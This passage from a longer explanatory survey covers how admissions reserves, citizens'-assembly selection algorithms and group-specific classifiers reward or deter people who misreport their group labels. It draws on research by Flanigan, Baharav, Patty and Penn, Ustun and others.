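| 80 and 20 separate places | 90 | 92 | 20 | 10% / 10% | 5 |
| 20 reserved places first, then 80 open | 90.5 | 90.5 | 24 | 9.5% / 11.9% | 0 |
| 80 open places first, then 20 reserved | 92.4 | 84.4 | 39 | 7.6% / 19.5% | 0 |

Only the separate places give both groups the same acceptance rate, and only they let some members of B gain by not claiming their label. The equal rates would disappear if everyone who could gain this way did so. Both cutoffs would then be 90.5, and 24 members of B would get in, 20 of them under their own label. The result would be the same as when 20 reserved places are filled first, except that the office's files would still show exactly 20 members of B admitted.

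Filling the open places first also leaves B's cutoff eight points below A's, so about 64 members of A would gain if they could obtain B's label. The office should choose this order only if it trusts its certificates.

Aygün and Bó prove that, with several labels, whenever some group that just misses its seats has better marks than people with fewer labels, no rule can both fill every set of seats with exactly the intended combination and be fair in their sense. In the eight-seat example, the exact targets require a place for student 9, whose only declared label is public school, but fairness requires that student 6, who has a better mark and more disadvantages, come before student 9.

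Their rule gives a weaker guarantee. For any combination of labels, it adds up the seats reserved for people with at least those labels and admits at least that many such people, if enough apply. In the programme with 80 seats, that means at least 40 students from public schools, including at least 20 with low incomes, at least 10 from minorities and at least 5 low-income minority students. But it no longer guarantees 15 seats for low-income students who are not from minorities. If low-income minority students had the best marks among all public-school applicants, they could take all 40 reserved seats.

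Whether that is a loss depends on what the reserves are for. Aygün and Bó argue that legislators want to help disadvantaged students, not to prescribe how many students have each combination of disadvantages. If so, the looser promise is enough. It is harder to accept when one disadvantaged group crowds out another, as low-income students from outside the minority might complain. A designer who shares their concern could reserve more seats for low-income students, but closing those seats to minority students would again give low-income minority students a reason to hide their minority status.

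Making it safe to claim a true label often doesn't change who is admitted. With the office's original scores, nobody in B scores above 80, and all three rules in the table admit the same people. A designer can check this from last year's results by comparing each set's cutoff with the cutoffs of the sets that require fewer labels. If every set was full and the set that required more labels always had the lower cutoff, overlapping sets would have admitted the same people as separate ones, as long as the designer fills the sets that require the most labels first and the open seats last. If the open seats are filled first, the best label holders may win some of them, and others with lower marks then take the reserved seats. Overlapping sets are still safer, because next year's applicants may be different.

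## Quota lotteries with self-reported labels

Overlapping reserves make it safe to claim a true label, but the method relies on nobody being able to invent one. Volunteers for a citizens' assembly can invent almost any answer, because organisers usually take their word for it. Quotas on a skewed pool always make some answers more valuable than others, so organisers can't remove the reward for lying. They can shrink it, and how much depends largely on the algorithm that draws the panel.

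### From invitation to panel

Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people and draw the panel from those who accept. The panel must meet a quota for each self-reported group, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. College graduates tend to accept more often than other people, so without quotas they would get too many seats.

Finding even one panel that meets every quota is hard, because each person counts towards several quotas at once. Older algorithms filled one seat at a time. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used one that researchers now call Legacy. At each step, Legacy looks for the most urgent quota, which is the one with the highest value of

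(seats still needed) / (people left in the pool who could fill them),

and picks one of those people at random. If it gets stuck, it starts again. Legacy finds panels, but nobody controls the chances that result. When Flanigan and colleagues ran it on ten real pools for their 2021 work on fair selection, some volunteers in nine of them had almost no chance. In the largest pool, where the average chance was 6.4%, Legacy gave some people 0.03% or less.

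Their replacement draws a whole panel at once. It builds a list of panels that meet the quotas, gives each panel a probability, and draws one. A volunteer's chance, π(i), is the total probability of the panels that include them. With k seats and n volunteers, the chances always add up to k, so the average is k/n. The organisers can then set the panels' probabilities to make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow, once they have decided how to measure equality. Researchers have studied several measures:

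- **Leximin** makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
- **Nash welfare** makes the product of all the chances as large as possible.
- **The p-norms** make the sum of |π(i) − k/n|^p as small as possible, for some p above 1. The larger p is, the more the biggest deviations from the average count.
- **Minimax** makes the highest chance as low as possible. It gives essentially the same results as a p-norm with p increased without limit.

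Leximin raised the lowest chance of selection in the largest pool to 2.6%. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used it to select more than 40 panels, and organisations in Denmark, Germany, Belgium and the United States had adopted it.

### How one lie can make a seat certain

Flanigan and colleagues later proved that under Leximin or Nash welfare a single liar can go from no chance of a seat to certainty, however large the pool. Their proof needs only two features with two answers each. Suppose half of a region's people live in cities and half in the country, and half of them have a degree. The organisers want ten people, of whom five must live in the country and five must have no degree. A hundred people volunteer:

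| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| City | 80 | 10 |
| Country | 10 | 0 |

All the country volunteers have degrees, so the five panel members without a degree must come from the city. Together with the five members from the country, they fill the panel, so no algorithm that meets the quotas can select any of the 80 city graduates.

Now one city graduate claims to live in the country and to have no degree. This person counts towards both quotas, so a panel that includes the liar needs only four country graduates and four city people without a degree. That leaves one seat for another city graduate. If x is the probability that the panel includes the liar, the chances are:

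- x for the liar;
- x/79 for each of the other city graduates;
- (5 − x)/10 for everybody else.

The lowest chance is x/79, and the only way to raise it is to raise x. Leximin therefore sets x to 1, which puts the liar on every panel. Nash welfare also sets x to 1, because the product of the chances is proportional to x^80 × (5 − x)^20, which increases until x = 4, and x cannot exceed 1. Both measures favor raising low chances and do almost nothing to limit high ones.

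Several liars can fill much of the panel. If four city graduates tell the same lie, Leximin selects all four, along with four honest city graduates, one country graduate and one city person without a degree. The panel is balanced by its reported labels, but nine of its ten members have degrees and nine live in the city.

The example is extreme, because an organiser who noticed that 80 of 100 volunteers had no chance of selection would probably loosen the quotas. But real pools normally lack some combinations of answers. One pool that Flanigan and colleagues studied had 312 volunteers with 182 different combinations. In all eight of their pools, nobody gave the scarcest answer to every question.

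### How fast the reward shrinks as the pool grows

Minimax and the p-norms directly limit high chances of selection. The table shows the liar's chance of a seat when the organisers recruit more volunteers in the same proportions and the liar is still the only person claiming to be a country resident without a degree.

| Volunteers | Average chance | Leximin or Nash welfare | 2-norm | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
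| 100 | 10% | 100% | 82% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

No algorithm that treats identical answers alike could do better than the minimax column. Under any such algorithm, a city graduate who lied only about their address would join the ten country graduates, and the eleven would share five seats, a 45% chance each. Under minimax, the double lie gives no better chance than that.

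Flanigan and colleagues prove that under a p-norm no liar, even in a coalition, can gain more than a constant times

k / n^(1 − 1/p).

For the 2-norm, a pool 100 times as large divides this limit by ten, and as p grows the divisor approaches 100. The decline in the example is faster than that of the 2-norm's limit because the limit covers the worst case. The same limit applies to the harm a coalition can do to an outsider, and the number of seats that c liars can shift is at most c times the limit. The limit holds even if the coalition is a fixed share of the pool. The proof assumes that the pool contains a set of well-represented combinations that could fill a panel by themselves, as the country graduates and the city people without a degree could.

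No algorithm in the family studied can make the gain shrink faster than k/n, for the same reason as in the climate panel. The proof covers coalitions of up to 5/64 of the pool, or about 8%.

The algorithms in the proofs give each group its share of seats only on average. A particular panel can miss a group's target by as many seats as there are features, so with seven features, a group due 20 seats could get 13. Most organisers require every panel to meet its quotas. Flanigan and colleagues expect the algorithms to rank the same under strict quotas, but they warn that such quotas may make all of them much more manipulable in the worst case.

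### Why the most robust objective shuts people out

Minimax lowers the highest chance even if this leaves other people with none. A pool adapted from a proof by Baharav and Flanigan shows how this happens. A panel of 30 must include 20 people from the country and 20 without a degree, and 600 people volunteer:

| Volunteers | Number | Chance under minimax | Chance under Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
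| Country, no degree | 100 | 10% | 13.3% |
| Country, degree | 200 | 5% | 3.3% |
| City, no degree | 200 | 5% | 3.3% |
| City, degree | 100 | 0% | 3.3% |

City graduates count towards neither quota. Each one takes up a seat, so the organisers need one more person who counts towards both. This raises the selection chance of country people without degrees, who are already the most likely to be chosen. Minimax avoids this by never choosing a city graduate, which excludes a sixth of the pool.

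This also happens in real pools. Flanigan and colleagues found that the 2-norm and the infinite norm each left at least one person with no chance of selection in all eight pools they studied. Minimax did the same in eight of the nine pools that Baharav and Flanigan examined, although Leximin gave everyone a chance in those pools. Often several sets of chances share the same highest chance, and an organiser could choose the set whose lowest chance is largest. Doing so raised the lowest chance well above zero in five of the eight affected pools, but left it at or close to zero in the other three.

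Excluding people is a serious fault when selecting an assembly. Organisers tell the public that anyone who volunteers might be chosen, but volunteers with certain combinations of answers would have no chance.

### Limiting both ends

Baharav and Flanigan designed an objective called Goldilocks to prevent chances that are too high or too low. It minimises

max(π) / (k/n) + γ × (k/n) / min(π),

where max(π) and min(π) are the highest and lowest chances, and γ sets how much weight the low end gets. Baharav and Flanigan mostly use γ = 1. A highest chance of twice the average then adds as much to the total as a lowest chance of half the average. A chance of zero makes the total infinite, so Goldilocks never excludes anyone who could sit on a valid panel. In the pool of 600 it gives the same chances as Leximin. In the pool with no country people without degrees, it gives the liar an 89% chance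 with 100 volunteers, 28% with 1,000 and 9% with 10,000, so it is much less robust than minimax there but improves as the pool grows.

A selection algorithm has to compromise between raising the lowest chance of selection and limiting what liars can gain. Suppose c of the n volunteers may lie. Baharav and Flanigan prove that any algorithm that guarantees everyone a chance of at least z must, in some pools, let a liar gain an amount proportional to c × z. Leximin keeps the lowest chance near the average, so a liar's gain can be proportional to c/n. If 1% of volunteers lie, this doesn't shrink however large the pool is. Goldilocks lets the lowest chance fall to about 1/(n√c) and keeps the gain to about √c/n, which falls by a factor of ten when the pool is 100 times larger and the share of liars stays the same.

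This guarantee has two conditions. Every honest volunteer must be able to sit on some valid panel, which was true in all nine of the real pools but not in the example with 80 excluded city graduates. Each combination of answers in the pool must also have more volunteers than the panel has seats. The real pools fall far short of this, averaging at most 3.7 volunteers per combination for panels of 20 to 110 seats. The evidence for Goldilocks in assemblies of the usual size therefore comes from experiments.

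Those experiments are encouraging. The table shows each algorithm's lowest chance of selection as a percentage of the best possible lowest chance, and its highest chance as a multiple of the best possible highest chance. It leaves out the four pools in which the quotas guarantee somebody a seat, because no algorithm can lower the highest chance in those pools.

| Volunteers / seats | Leximin | Minimax | Goldilocks |
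|---|---|---|---|
| 239 / 30 | 100%, 2.0 times | 0%, 1.0 times | 72%, 1.1 times |
| 312 / 35 | 100%, 1.33 times | 0%, 1.0 times | 90%, 1.0 times |
| 404 / 40 | 100%, 1.17 times | 0%, 1.0 times | 95%, 1.0 times |
| 70 / 24 | 100%, 1.11 times | 25%, 1.0 times | 100%, 1.09 times |
| 321 / 30 | 100%, 3.5 times | 0%, 1.0 times | 70%, 1.38 times |

Goldilocks brings both the lowest and the highest selection chance within about 10% of their best possible values in seven of the nine pools. Nobody knew beforehand that any algorithm could do this, since the two best values may require different lotteries.

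### Choosing at random among all valid panels

Leximin and Goldilocks usually draw from a short list of panels, although the quotas may allow an enormous number. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes an algorithm that gives every valid panel the same probability. It is called MaxEntropy because this lottery has the highest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Organisers can explain the lottery simply, as drawing k volunteers at random and starting again until a draw meets all the quotas. Running it that way would take far too long in practice, so the algorithm counts the panels that meet as many of the quotas as its memory allows, draws from those, and rejects any panel that breaks the remaining quotas.

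The paper proves that MaxEntropy limits a liar's gain to a constant times k/n, the best possible rate, while meeting the quotas on every panel and avoiding the exclusions that minimax causes. The proof assumes, much like the one for the p-norms, that some set of combinations can fill a panel and that each combination in the set includes at least a share κ of the pool, plus k people.

However, the constant is enormous. The proof limits any volunteer's chance of selection to k / (κ^k × n). With a ten-seat panel and κ = 0.1, this is below 100% only if the pool has more than 100 billion people. The limit becomes useful only as pools grow very large, so it doesn't protect an assembly with a few hundred volunteers.

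The example with the missing combination shows how much a liar can gain at realistic sizes. With 100 honest volunteers, 63,504 panels meet the quotas. When one city graduate claims to be a country resident without a degree, about 3.5 million more panels become possible, all of which include the liar. MaxEntropy gives every panel the same probability, so the liar's chance of selection is 98%. With 1,000 volunteers it is 68%, and with 10,000 it is 17%. Goldilocks gives 28% and 9% for the two larger pools. This is one artificial pool, and MaxEntropy may do better in others, but it shows that a good rate doesn't guarantee a small reward for lying.

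The researchers tested MaxEntropy on 86 real selection problems, far more than earlier studies used, and it produced a panel within the time limits in 78 of them. The eight failures all had at least eight features. They didn't test manipulation. They compared how equal the chances were in the 47 problems that all the algorithms could handle:

| | Legacy | MaxEntropy | Goldilocks | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
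| Lowest chance, median problem | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Highest chance, average over problems | 88% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Highest chance, median problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In at least half of these problems, every algorithm made somebody practically certain of a seat. This suggests a problem with the quotas, because if only one volunteer can fill a required seat, someone who falsely reports the same combination of answers will have an even chance of taking it under any algorithm.

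MaxEntropy produced more varied panels, with about 10% more distinct combinations of answers than Leximin's. Organisers who want both variety and fairer chances can use a second version, FairMaxEntropy, which takes a set of selection chances from Leximin or Goldilocks and finds the most random lottery that produces them. A liar's gain depends only on these chances, so a version that uses Leximin's would be just as vulnerable to lying.

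### Simple lies in real pools

Flanigan and colleagues tested simple lies on the eight real pools, which they enlarged by copying every volunteer several times. The gain from lying about a single feature stayed high under Leximin and Nash welfare no matter how many copies they added, but it fell quickly under the 2-norm and the infinity norm.

Copying existing volunteers can't create a combination of answers that nobody has, so a liar who reported the scarcest answer to every question never faced a competitor with the same answers. This helps to explain why the strategy kept working under Leximin. A real pool ten times as large would probably include a few people with the missing combination, and they would share the advantage. The experiments may therefore understate how much a larger pool helps under Leximin. They may also overstate how much it helps under the other algorithms, since copying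 gives every existing combination more members than new volunteers would.

Baharav and Flanigan tested the scarcest-answer lie against Goldilocks. In two of the three pools they present, the liar gained far less than under Maximin, a simpler version of Leximin that raises only the lowest chance. In the third, the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat, and both algorithms were easy to manipulate. When they doubled that pool, the liar's gain fell under Goldilocks but not under Maximin.

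This lie deserves the most attention because it resembles the lies organisers describe, in which people mostly claim to belong to marginalised groups that are scarce in the pool. Collusion seems rare today, but Baharav and Flanigan think it could become more common if assemblies gain political weight. Some already have it. In Ireland, recommendations from two assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

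### What an organiser can change

Flanigan and colleagues conclude that even doubling today's volunteer pools would substantially reduce the reward for lying, provided that the algorithm keeps anyone's chance of selection from getting too high. With Leximin, a larger pool may not help. The cost of enlarging the pool is mostly postage, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of volunteers, but in some countries sending invitations is complicated. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes organisers who divide recruitment into 42 separate draws, one for each combination of federal state and municipality size category.

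Organisers can also recruit a less skewed pool by sending more letters to groups that seldom reply. Flanigan and colleagues measure skew by dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the pool, then subtracting the smallest result from the largest. The climate panel scores about 4.2. The eight real pools range from 3.2 to 15.3, and liars gained more, relative to the average chance, in pools with higher scores.

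Of the algorithms that leave nobody out unnecessarily, Goldilocks has the best evidence that it resists lying, and organisers have already used a version of it. Leximin is a reasonable choice when organisers can verify all the features, because it then gives the least favoured volunteers the best possible chance of selection. Organisers can also test the algorithms on their own pool by adding one volunteer with the scarcest answers, running each algorithm, and seeing how likely that volunteer is to be selected.

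Organisers can also let the public check the draw. With Goldilocks, they can publish 1,000 numbered panels, without names, and pick one with a lottery machine. Anyone can then work out a volunteer's chance by counting the panels that include them. Baharav and Flanigan found that converting the Goldilocks lottery into this form barely changed the highest and lowest chances. MaxEntropy needs a longer list. With 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 panels, there is at least a 99% probability that every published chance will be within 2.5 percentage points of the intended one.

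Each quota on a skewed feature gives people another way to gain by lying. Flanigan and colleagues removed features from one real pool, starting with the most skewed. The gain from lying soon fell under every algorithm except Leximin, which remained manipulable until very little skew was left.

The most skewed features are often the ones that organisers care about most. On a climate panel, removing the quota on concern about climate change would remove the incentive to lie about it, but less concerned people would also lose most of their seats. *Maximally Random Sortition* reports 554 trials that each left out the quotas for one feature and checked whether the panel met them anyway. MaxEntropy was more likely to meet them than the usual versions of Leximin and Goldilocks, which choose from short lists of panels that often included none meeting the quotas. No algorithm met them often when the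 pool was very skewed on the missing feature.

Keeping a quota is safer when organisers can check the answer, and checking one feature can protect the quota on another. In the pool of 1,000 where everyone from the country has a degree, a city graduate who lies about both features is certain of a seat under Leximin. If the organisers check addresses, they can only pretend to have no degree, and would share five seats with 100 other people, for a chance of about 5%.

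## Rules under which no group prefers another group's treatment

A lottery with quotas on a skewed pool always gives some people a reason to lie about their group. Some designers instead seek a rule that is envy-free across groups, meaning that nobody would do better as a member of another group. People would then have no reason to claim a false label, and the designer would not need to check labels. A rule that ignores labels easily meets this standard. Whether a rule that treats groups differently can meet it depends on what people want and what they know when they choose a label.

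### When a test measures one group less accurately

One reason to treat groups differently is that a test is less accurate for one of them. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, model this case in four steps:

1. Each person belongs to a group g and knows their own circumstances, such as how hard they would find it to prepare for a course.
2. They choose one of two behaviours, such as preparing or not preparing.
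3. The behaviour produces a noisy signal, such as a pass or a fail. The signal matches the behaviour with probability φ(g), which is at least one half and can differ between groups.
4. The rule accepts people with a probability that depends on their signal and their group. Call it p(g) after a pass and q(g) after a fail.

The chance of acceptance is then

P(accept | prepared, g) = φ(g) p(g) + (1 − φ(g)) q(g)

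P(accept | unprepared, g) = (1 − φ(g)) p(g) + φ(g) q(g).

Error rates are equal when each of these chances is the same in both groups.

Suppose the test is right about 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and the office accepts everyone who passes. Prepared applicants have a 90% chance of acceptance in A and 70% in B, so those in B would rather be in A. Unprepared applicants have a 10% chance in A and 30% in B, so those in A would rather be in B. The office can remove both preferences by relying less on A's results. If it accepts 75% of the members of A who pass and 25% of those who fail, prepared applicants have a 70% chance in either group and unprepared ones a 30% chance. But the office then makes the wrong decision about three in ten members of A instead of one in ten.

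Patty and Penn prove that when there are only two possible decisions and people's preferences don't depend on their group, a rule is envy-free across groups exactly when its error rates are the same in every group. If they are, a given behaviour brings the same chances in every group, so nobody can gain by changing groups. Conversely, suppose prepared applicants had a better chance in A than in B. The model assumes that some people in every group choose each behaviour, so somebody in B prepares and would do better by preparing as a member of A.

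Both conditions are needed. If two groups want opposite decisions, a rule can give each group what it wants, so nobody envies anyone even though the groups' error rates are far apart. With three or more decisions, a rule can have error rates that differ between groups only on decisions people don't care about, which also causes no envy.

### The applicant who keeps their own test

In this model, people who change groups also take on the accuracy of the new group's test. Patty and Penn defend the assumption with a comparison: it stops a lawyer from becoming a doctor by sitting the bar exam. But somebody who ticks a different box on a form changes only the label. In the example, an applicant who reports the other group but takes the same test as before has these chances:

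| Applicant | Chance with the true label | Chance with the other label |
|---|---|---|
| A, prepared | 70% | 90% |
| A, unprepared | 30% | 10% |
| B, prepared | 70% | 60% |
| B, unprepared | 30% | 40% |

Prepared members of A gain 20 points by reporting B, because their results are accurate and the rule accepts everyone in B who passes. Unprepared members of B gain 10 points by reporting A. Both groups have equal error rates and the rule is envy-free by Patty and Penn's definition, yet some members of each group gain by lying.

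People who already know their results can gain even more by switching labels. A member of A who has passed has a 75% chance of getting in under label A and a 100% chance under label B. A member of B who has failed has no chance under label B and a 25% chance under label A.

The same thing happens with cutoffs. Suppose the test scores everyone in B ten points too low, and the office corrects for this by setting the cutoff at 90 for A and 80 for B. Equally able people have equal chances, so somebody who knew only their ability and preparation would have no reason to prefer either group. But a member of A who knows she scored 85 gets in only by reporting B. If people can choose labels freely after seeing a single score, only a common cutoff removes the incentive to switch.

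Patty and Penn's theorem therefore fits labels that determine how an institution measures people, such as the language in which a candidate sits an exam. It fits loans or licences better than university places, because in the model one person's result doesn't depend on what other people do. Patty and Penn list hiring among the cases where that assumption fails.

### Changing what a decision is worth

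Even when error rates are equal, acceptance can be weaker evidence of preparation in one group than in another. Suppose half of group A and a quarter of group B prepare, and a rule accepts 70% of the prepared and 30% of the unprepared in each group. Then 70% of the accepted members of A are prepared, but only 44% of those in B. An employer who knew this would give less weight to acceptance for a member of B. Predictive parity requires these two percentages to be equal. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a rule can satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates only in special cases, such as when both groups prepare at the same rate.

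But groups might behave alike if the rule encouraged them to. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let the designer also choose the stakes, r(g), meaning how much better acceptance is than rejection for a member of group g. A person whose cost of preparing is c prepares if

c ≤ r(g) × [P(accept | prepared) − P(accept | unprepared)].

The designer first equalises the error rates, by adding randomness as in the example, and then sets the stakes so that the same share of each group prepares. Penn and Patty prove this always works if the stakes can differ between groups. They give three examples with normally distributed costs. The table shows the results for acceptance rates of 70% and 30%, which make the bracket equal 0.4. A negative cost means the person would prepare without any reward.

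| Costs in group X (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in group Y | Share who prepare without a reward, X / Y | Stakes, X / Y | Share who then prepare in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% / 16% | 0 / 2.5 | 50% |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50% / 16% | 5 / 5 | 84% |
| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 50% / 84% | −5 / −5 | 16% |

Penn and Patty treat everyone's group as fixed. If people could choose their group, the unequal stakes in the top row would give them a reason to switch. Acceptance is worth nothing to members of X and 2.5 to members of Y, so every member of X would gain at least 0.75 by joining Y, even without preparing. The two groups have equal error rates, but the theorem about envy no longer applies because the same decision is worth more in one group. Fines that rise with income also attach different stakes to the same decision, which gives people a reason to understate their income.

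With the costs in the middle row, equal stakes are enough, and a person who switched groups, and so also switched tests, would gain nothing. This is possible whenever the groups' cost curves cross at a positive cost, meaning that the same share of each group has costs below that value. The bottom row also has equal stakes, but they reward rejection, so fewer people prepare than if there were no rule. A designer who expects switching should therefore check whether equal positive stakes would work before offering one group higher stakes.

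### Rules that each group would choose for itself

In 2017 the computer scientist Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues proposed preferred treatment, a fairness criterion based on preferences instead of equal rates. It requires that each group benefit at least as much from its own classifier as it would from another group's. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) describes a group's benefit in this criterion as the share of its members who would get the favourable outcome. A companion criterion, preferred impact, compares each group's classifier with one trained to equalise the groups.

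The admissions office fails the test of preferred treatment. With its original scores, 10% of group A clear their own cutoff of 90, but 28% would clear group B's cutoff of 72. When a rule uses one score, the group with the higher cutoff always prefers the other group's cutoff.

When people have several relevant traits, groups can face different rules without any group preferring another's. Suppose a college tests both maths and essay writing, and accepts members of group A who pass maths and members of group B who pass the essay. In group A, 30% pass maths and 10% pass the essay, while in group B, 10% pass maths and 30% pass the essay. Each group's acceptance rate is three times what it would be under the other group's rule.

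But some individuals would still gain by switching. If the two results are independent, 7% of group A pass the essay and fail maths, and each of them could get in by reporting B. Balcan, Dick and colleagues object to group criteria because the result for an individual can be plainly unfair. Under their stricter definition, a rule is envy-free if no individual prefers anyone else's chances of each outcome to their own.

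That definition works well when people want different things. In their example, Bob has a worse credit card than Alice but prefers his own because its rewards suit him. When everybody wants the same thing, such as a place at a university, the definition requires a plain lottery that gives everybody the same chance.

A designer also needs to know whether a rule that causes no envy among the people in a sample will cause little envy among everyone else. Balcan, Dick and colleagues prove that a fairly small sample is enough if the rule comes from a simple family. Without that restriction, the sample may have to grow exponentially with the number of traits.

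### A separate classifier for each group

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, applied the idea of group preferences to fields such as medicine, where people usually want an accurate prediction, whether or not it is favourable. In their example, the same features point to opposite outcomes in two groups. A single classifier misclassifies a third of group A and two thirds of group B. Making it equally accurate for both groups means misclassifying half of each. Using a separate classifier for each group misclassifies a third of each.

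Write error(z, h) for the share of group z about whom classifier h is wrong. Ustun and colleagues require two guarantees for every group z:

- **Rationality:** error(z, own classifier) ≤ error(z, classifier trained on everyone without labels).
- **Envy-freeness:** error(z, own classifier) ≤ error(z, any other group's classifier).

If rationality fails, the group would do better by withholding its label, and if envy-freeness fails, by giving a false one.

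Training a classifier for every combination of age, sex and other traits would leave some groups with too little data, so the procedure decides which splits are worth making:

1. Train one classifier on everybody.
2. Consider every way to split a group by one more trait, and train a classifier for each part using only its own data. Choose the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes, using exact optimisation instead of the usual smooth approximation.
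3. Make the split that seems least likely to break either guarantee, and repeat until no group is large enough to split.
4. Test every version produced along the way on data that the training didn't use. Discard any version in which some group does significantly worse with its own classifier than with the common one or another group's.
5. From the remaining versions, choose the one with the lowest error for the worst-served group.

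If every group has its own classifier, both guarantees hold on the training data after step 2. No other classifier of that type makes fewer mistakes on a group's data than the group's own, so the group can't prefer another. The earlier method of Zafar and colleagues uses an approximation and sometimes broke the guarantees even on the training data.

Ustun and colleagues compared the methods on new data from five datasets. In the table, a violation is a group that did significantly better with the common classifier or another group's classifier than with its own.

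| Prediction | Groups | Violations, method of Zafar and colleagues | Violations, Ustun and colleagues | Classifiers they used | Largest gain in accuracy for any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 10.0 points |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30.8 points |
| Rearrest | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 points |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 points |
| Violent reoffending | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 14.4 points |

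The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that nobody has a reason to switch. The tests assume the guarantees hold unless the data show otherwise, so they can miss violations in small groups. Ustun and colleagues also calculate how many people a group needs for the guarantees to hold with high probability. With four groups, 1,000 possible classifiers and a 10-point gap between a group's best and second-best option, their formula gives more than 46,000 people per group for 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough, since the formula covers the worst case.

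Another weakness of the rearrest and reoffending results is that defendants want a prediction of low risk, whether or not it is accurate. Two classifiers could therefore satisfy both guarantees and still give defendants an obvious reason to claim the group label that gets the more lenient of the two.

### People who do better than their group by lying

Both guarantees are about a group's total number of mistakes. Suppose a group has 100 members, and its own classifier and another group's are both right about 60 of them. Its own is also right about 20 others, the other group's is right about a different 15, and both are wrong about the last five. As a whole, the group does better with its own classifier, which is right about 80 people instead of 75, but 15 members would get a correct prediction only by reporting the other group.

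Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, divided five datasets by race, sex or age and trained an ordinary classifier for each part. On new data, between 7% and 21% of people got a wrong prediction from their own group's classifier but a right one from the other group's classifier or from one shared by both groups.

These people don't necessarily have a reason to lie. A patient who sees two different predictions usually can't tell which is right, so their best guide is the average accuracy for their group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, prove that people maximise their expected accuracy by reporting truthfully if both guarantees hold. Because this expectation is an average over the whole group, the result doesn't cover a patient who has relevant information that the model lacks, or a college applicant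 who can see at once which label gets her in.

### How often clinical models break the guarantees

Medical models often use group labels without any such guarantee. Suriyakumar and colleagues examined six clinical datasets using the standard approach, a single model with an adjustment for each age band, sex or other label. In four of the six, at least one group would have had significantly fewer wrong predictions if it had withheld or changed its label. When they instead measured how well the model ranked patients, or how reliable its risk estimates were, the same was true in five of the six.

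An invented example shows how the model can fail. Among 101 people, all the young men and old women have a disease, and none of the young women or old men do. A model without labels predicts that nobody is ill and makes 50 mistakes. A model that adds one adjustment for being young and another for being female makes 24 mistakes. But it is wrong about all 24 young women, because both adjustments raise their estimated risk. A young woman would do better by withholding her sex and age, because the model without labels correctly predicts that she is healthy.

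Something similar happened with real data on sleep apnoea. Adding age and sex lowered the error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also studied a model that predicts whether patients with acute kidney injury will die in intensive care. For men whose recorded race was neither black nor white, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points if they had reported being either black or white. The exact figure is uncertain because the test sample had only about 400 patients across six groups. The finding still matters for doctors who adjust predictions by race, because the study checked whether the adjustment helps each group.

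No single training method avoided the problem. Separate models removed every violation in one dataset on heart patients, but in another dataset they raised the error rate by 10 points for patients over 30 with HIV. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend checking every model. If a group does worse because the model uses its label, they recommend giving that group the predictions of whichever model works best for it. The check needs only one extra model, trained without group labels.

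### Letting people decide whether to report

A designer can also let people withhold labels and tell them how much reporting would improve their predictions. The systems in *Participatory Personalization in Classification* choose among many candidate models, including the one trained without labels. In one version, the system requests one label at a time and shows how much each answer would improve the prediction. The designers remove any question that doesn't reliably help. In a model of deaths in intensive care, for example, patients with HIV learn that reporting their age would cut the error rate by an estimated 21.5 percentage points if they are over 30 and by zero if they are younger.

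On six clinical tasks, this version had an error rate 0.7 to 11.2 points lower than a standard model's and requested less information. One group in one dataset still did significantly worse than it would have with the model that used no labels.

Letting people skip a question and then guessing the answer is a poor substitute. In one dataset, a wrong guess could raise a group's error rate by 4.6 points, so people who wanted to keep a label private would be worse off.

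The incentive guarantee in these systems compares reporting a true label with withholding it, as the guarantee for places under overlapping reserves does. It doesn't protect against false claims. The experiments assume that people report whenever it helps them, and nobody has yet tested the systems with real patients. If many people opt out, the data will no longer represent everyone and will be a poor basis for retraining.

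### Groups that nobody declares

Cai and colleagues do not have people declare a group. Instead, they train a neural network that sorts people into groups by their other features, together with a classifier for each group. They train each classifier to be accurate on its own group, and the network to send people to the classifier that suits them best. Without an extra term in the training objective that favours groups of equal size, the network tended to put most people into one group.

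On the same five datasets, the method was more accurate than both a single classifier and separate classifiers for recorded groups. Another classifier would have served between 2% and 13% of people better. On the income data, this share was about 9%, compared with 8% for separate classifiers by race.

People can't switch groups under such a system by reporting a different label, but they may be able to change the features that decide their group. The method may also bring back distinctions that the designer meant to avoid. In the rearrest data, the two groups it found differed in race, sex and age, even though the method had not used the sensitive label. The groups might therefore conflict with a law or policy that forbids separate treatment by race.

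### Dividing goods among people who pick a group

So far, each person has received one decision or prediction. When people receive several items, a rule can compensate someone who misses the best one. *For One and All* (Scarlett, Teh and Zick, 2023) gives the example of a conference that assigns expert reviewers to papers. Authors first declare a subject area for their paper, and the organisers want to be fair to each paper and each area.

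Since nobody can divide a reviewer in half, exact fairness may be impossible. Scarlett and colleagues use two approximate standards:

- **Between individuals:** nobody would envy another person's bundle if one item were missing from it. A stronger version requires this whichever item is missing, even the least valuable.
- **Between groups:** the same comparison, using the average value per member of each group.

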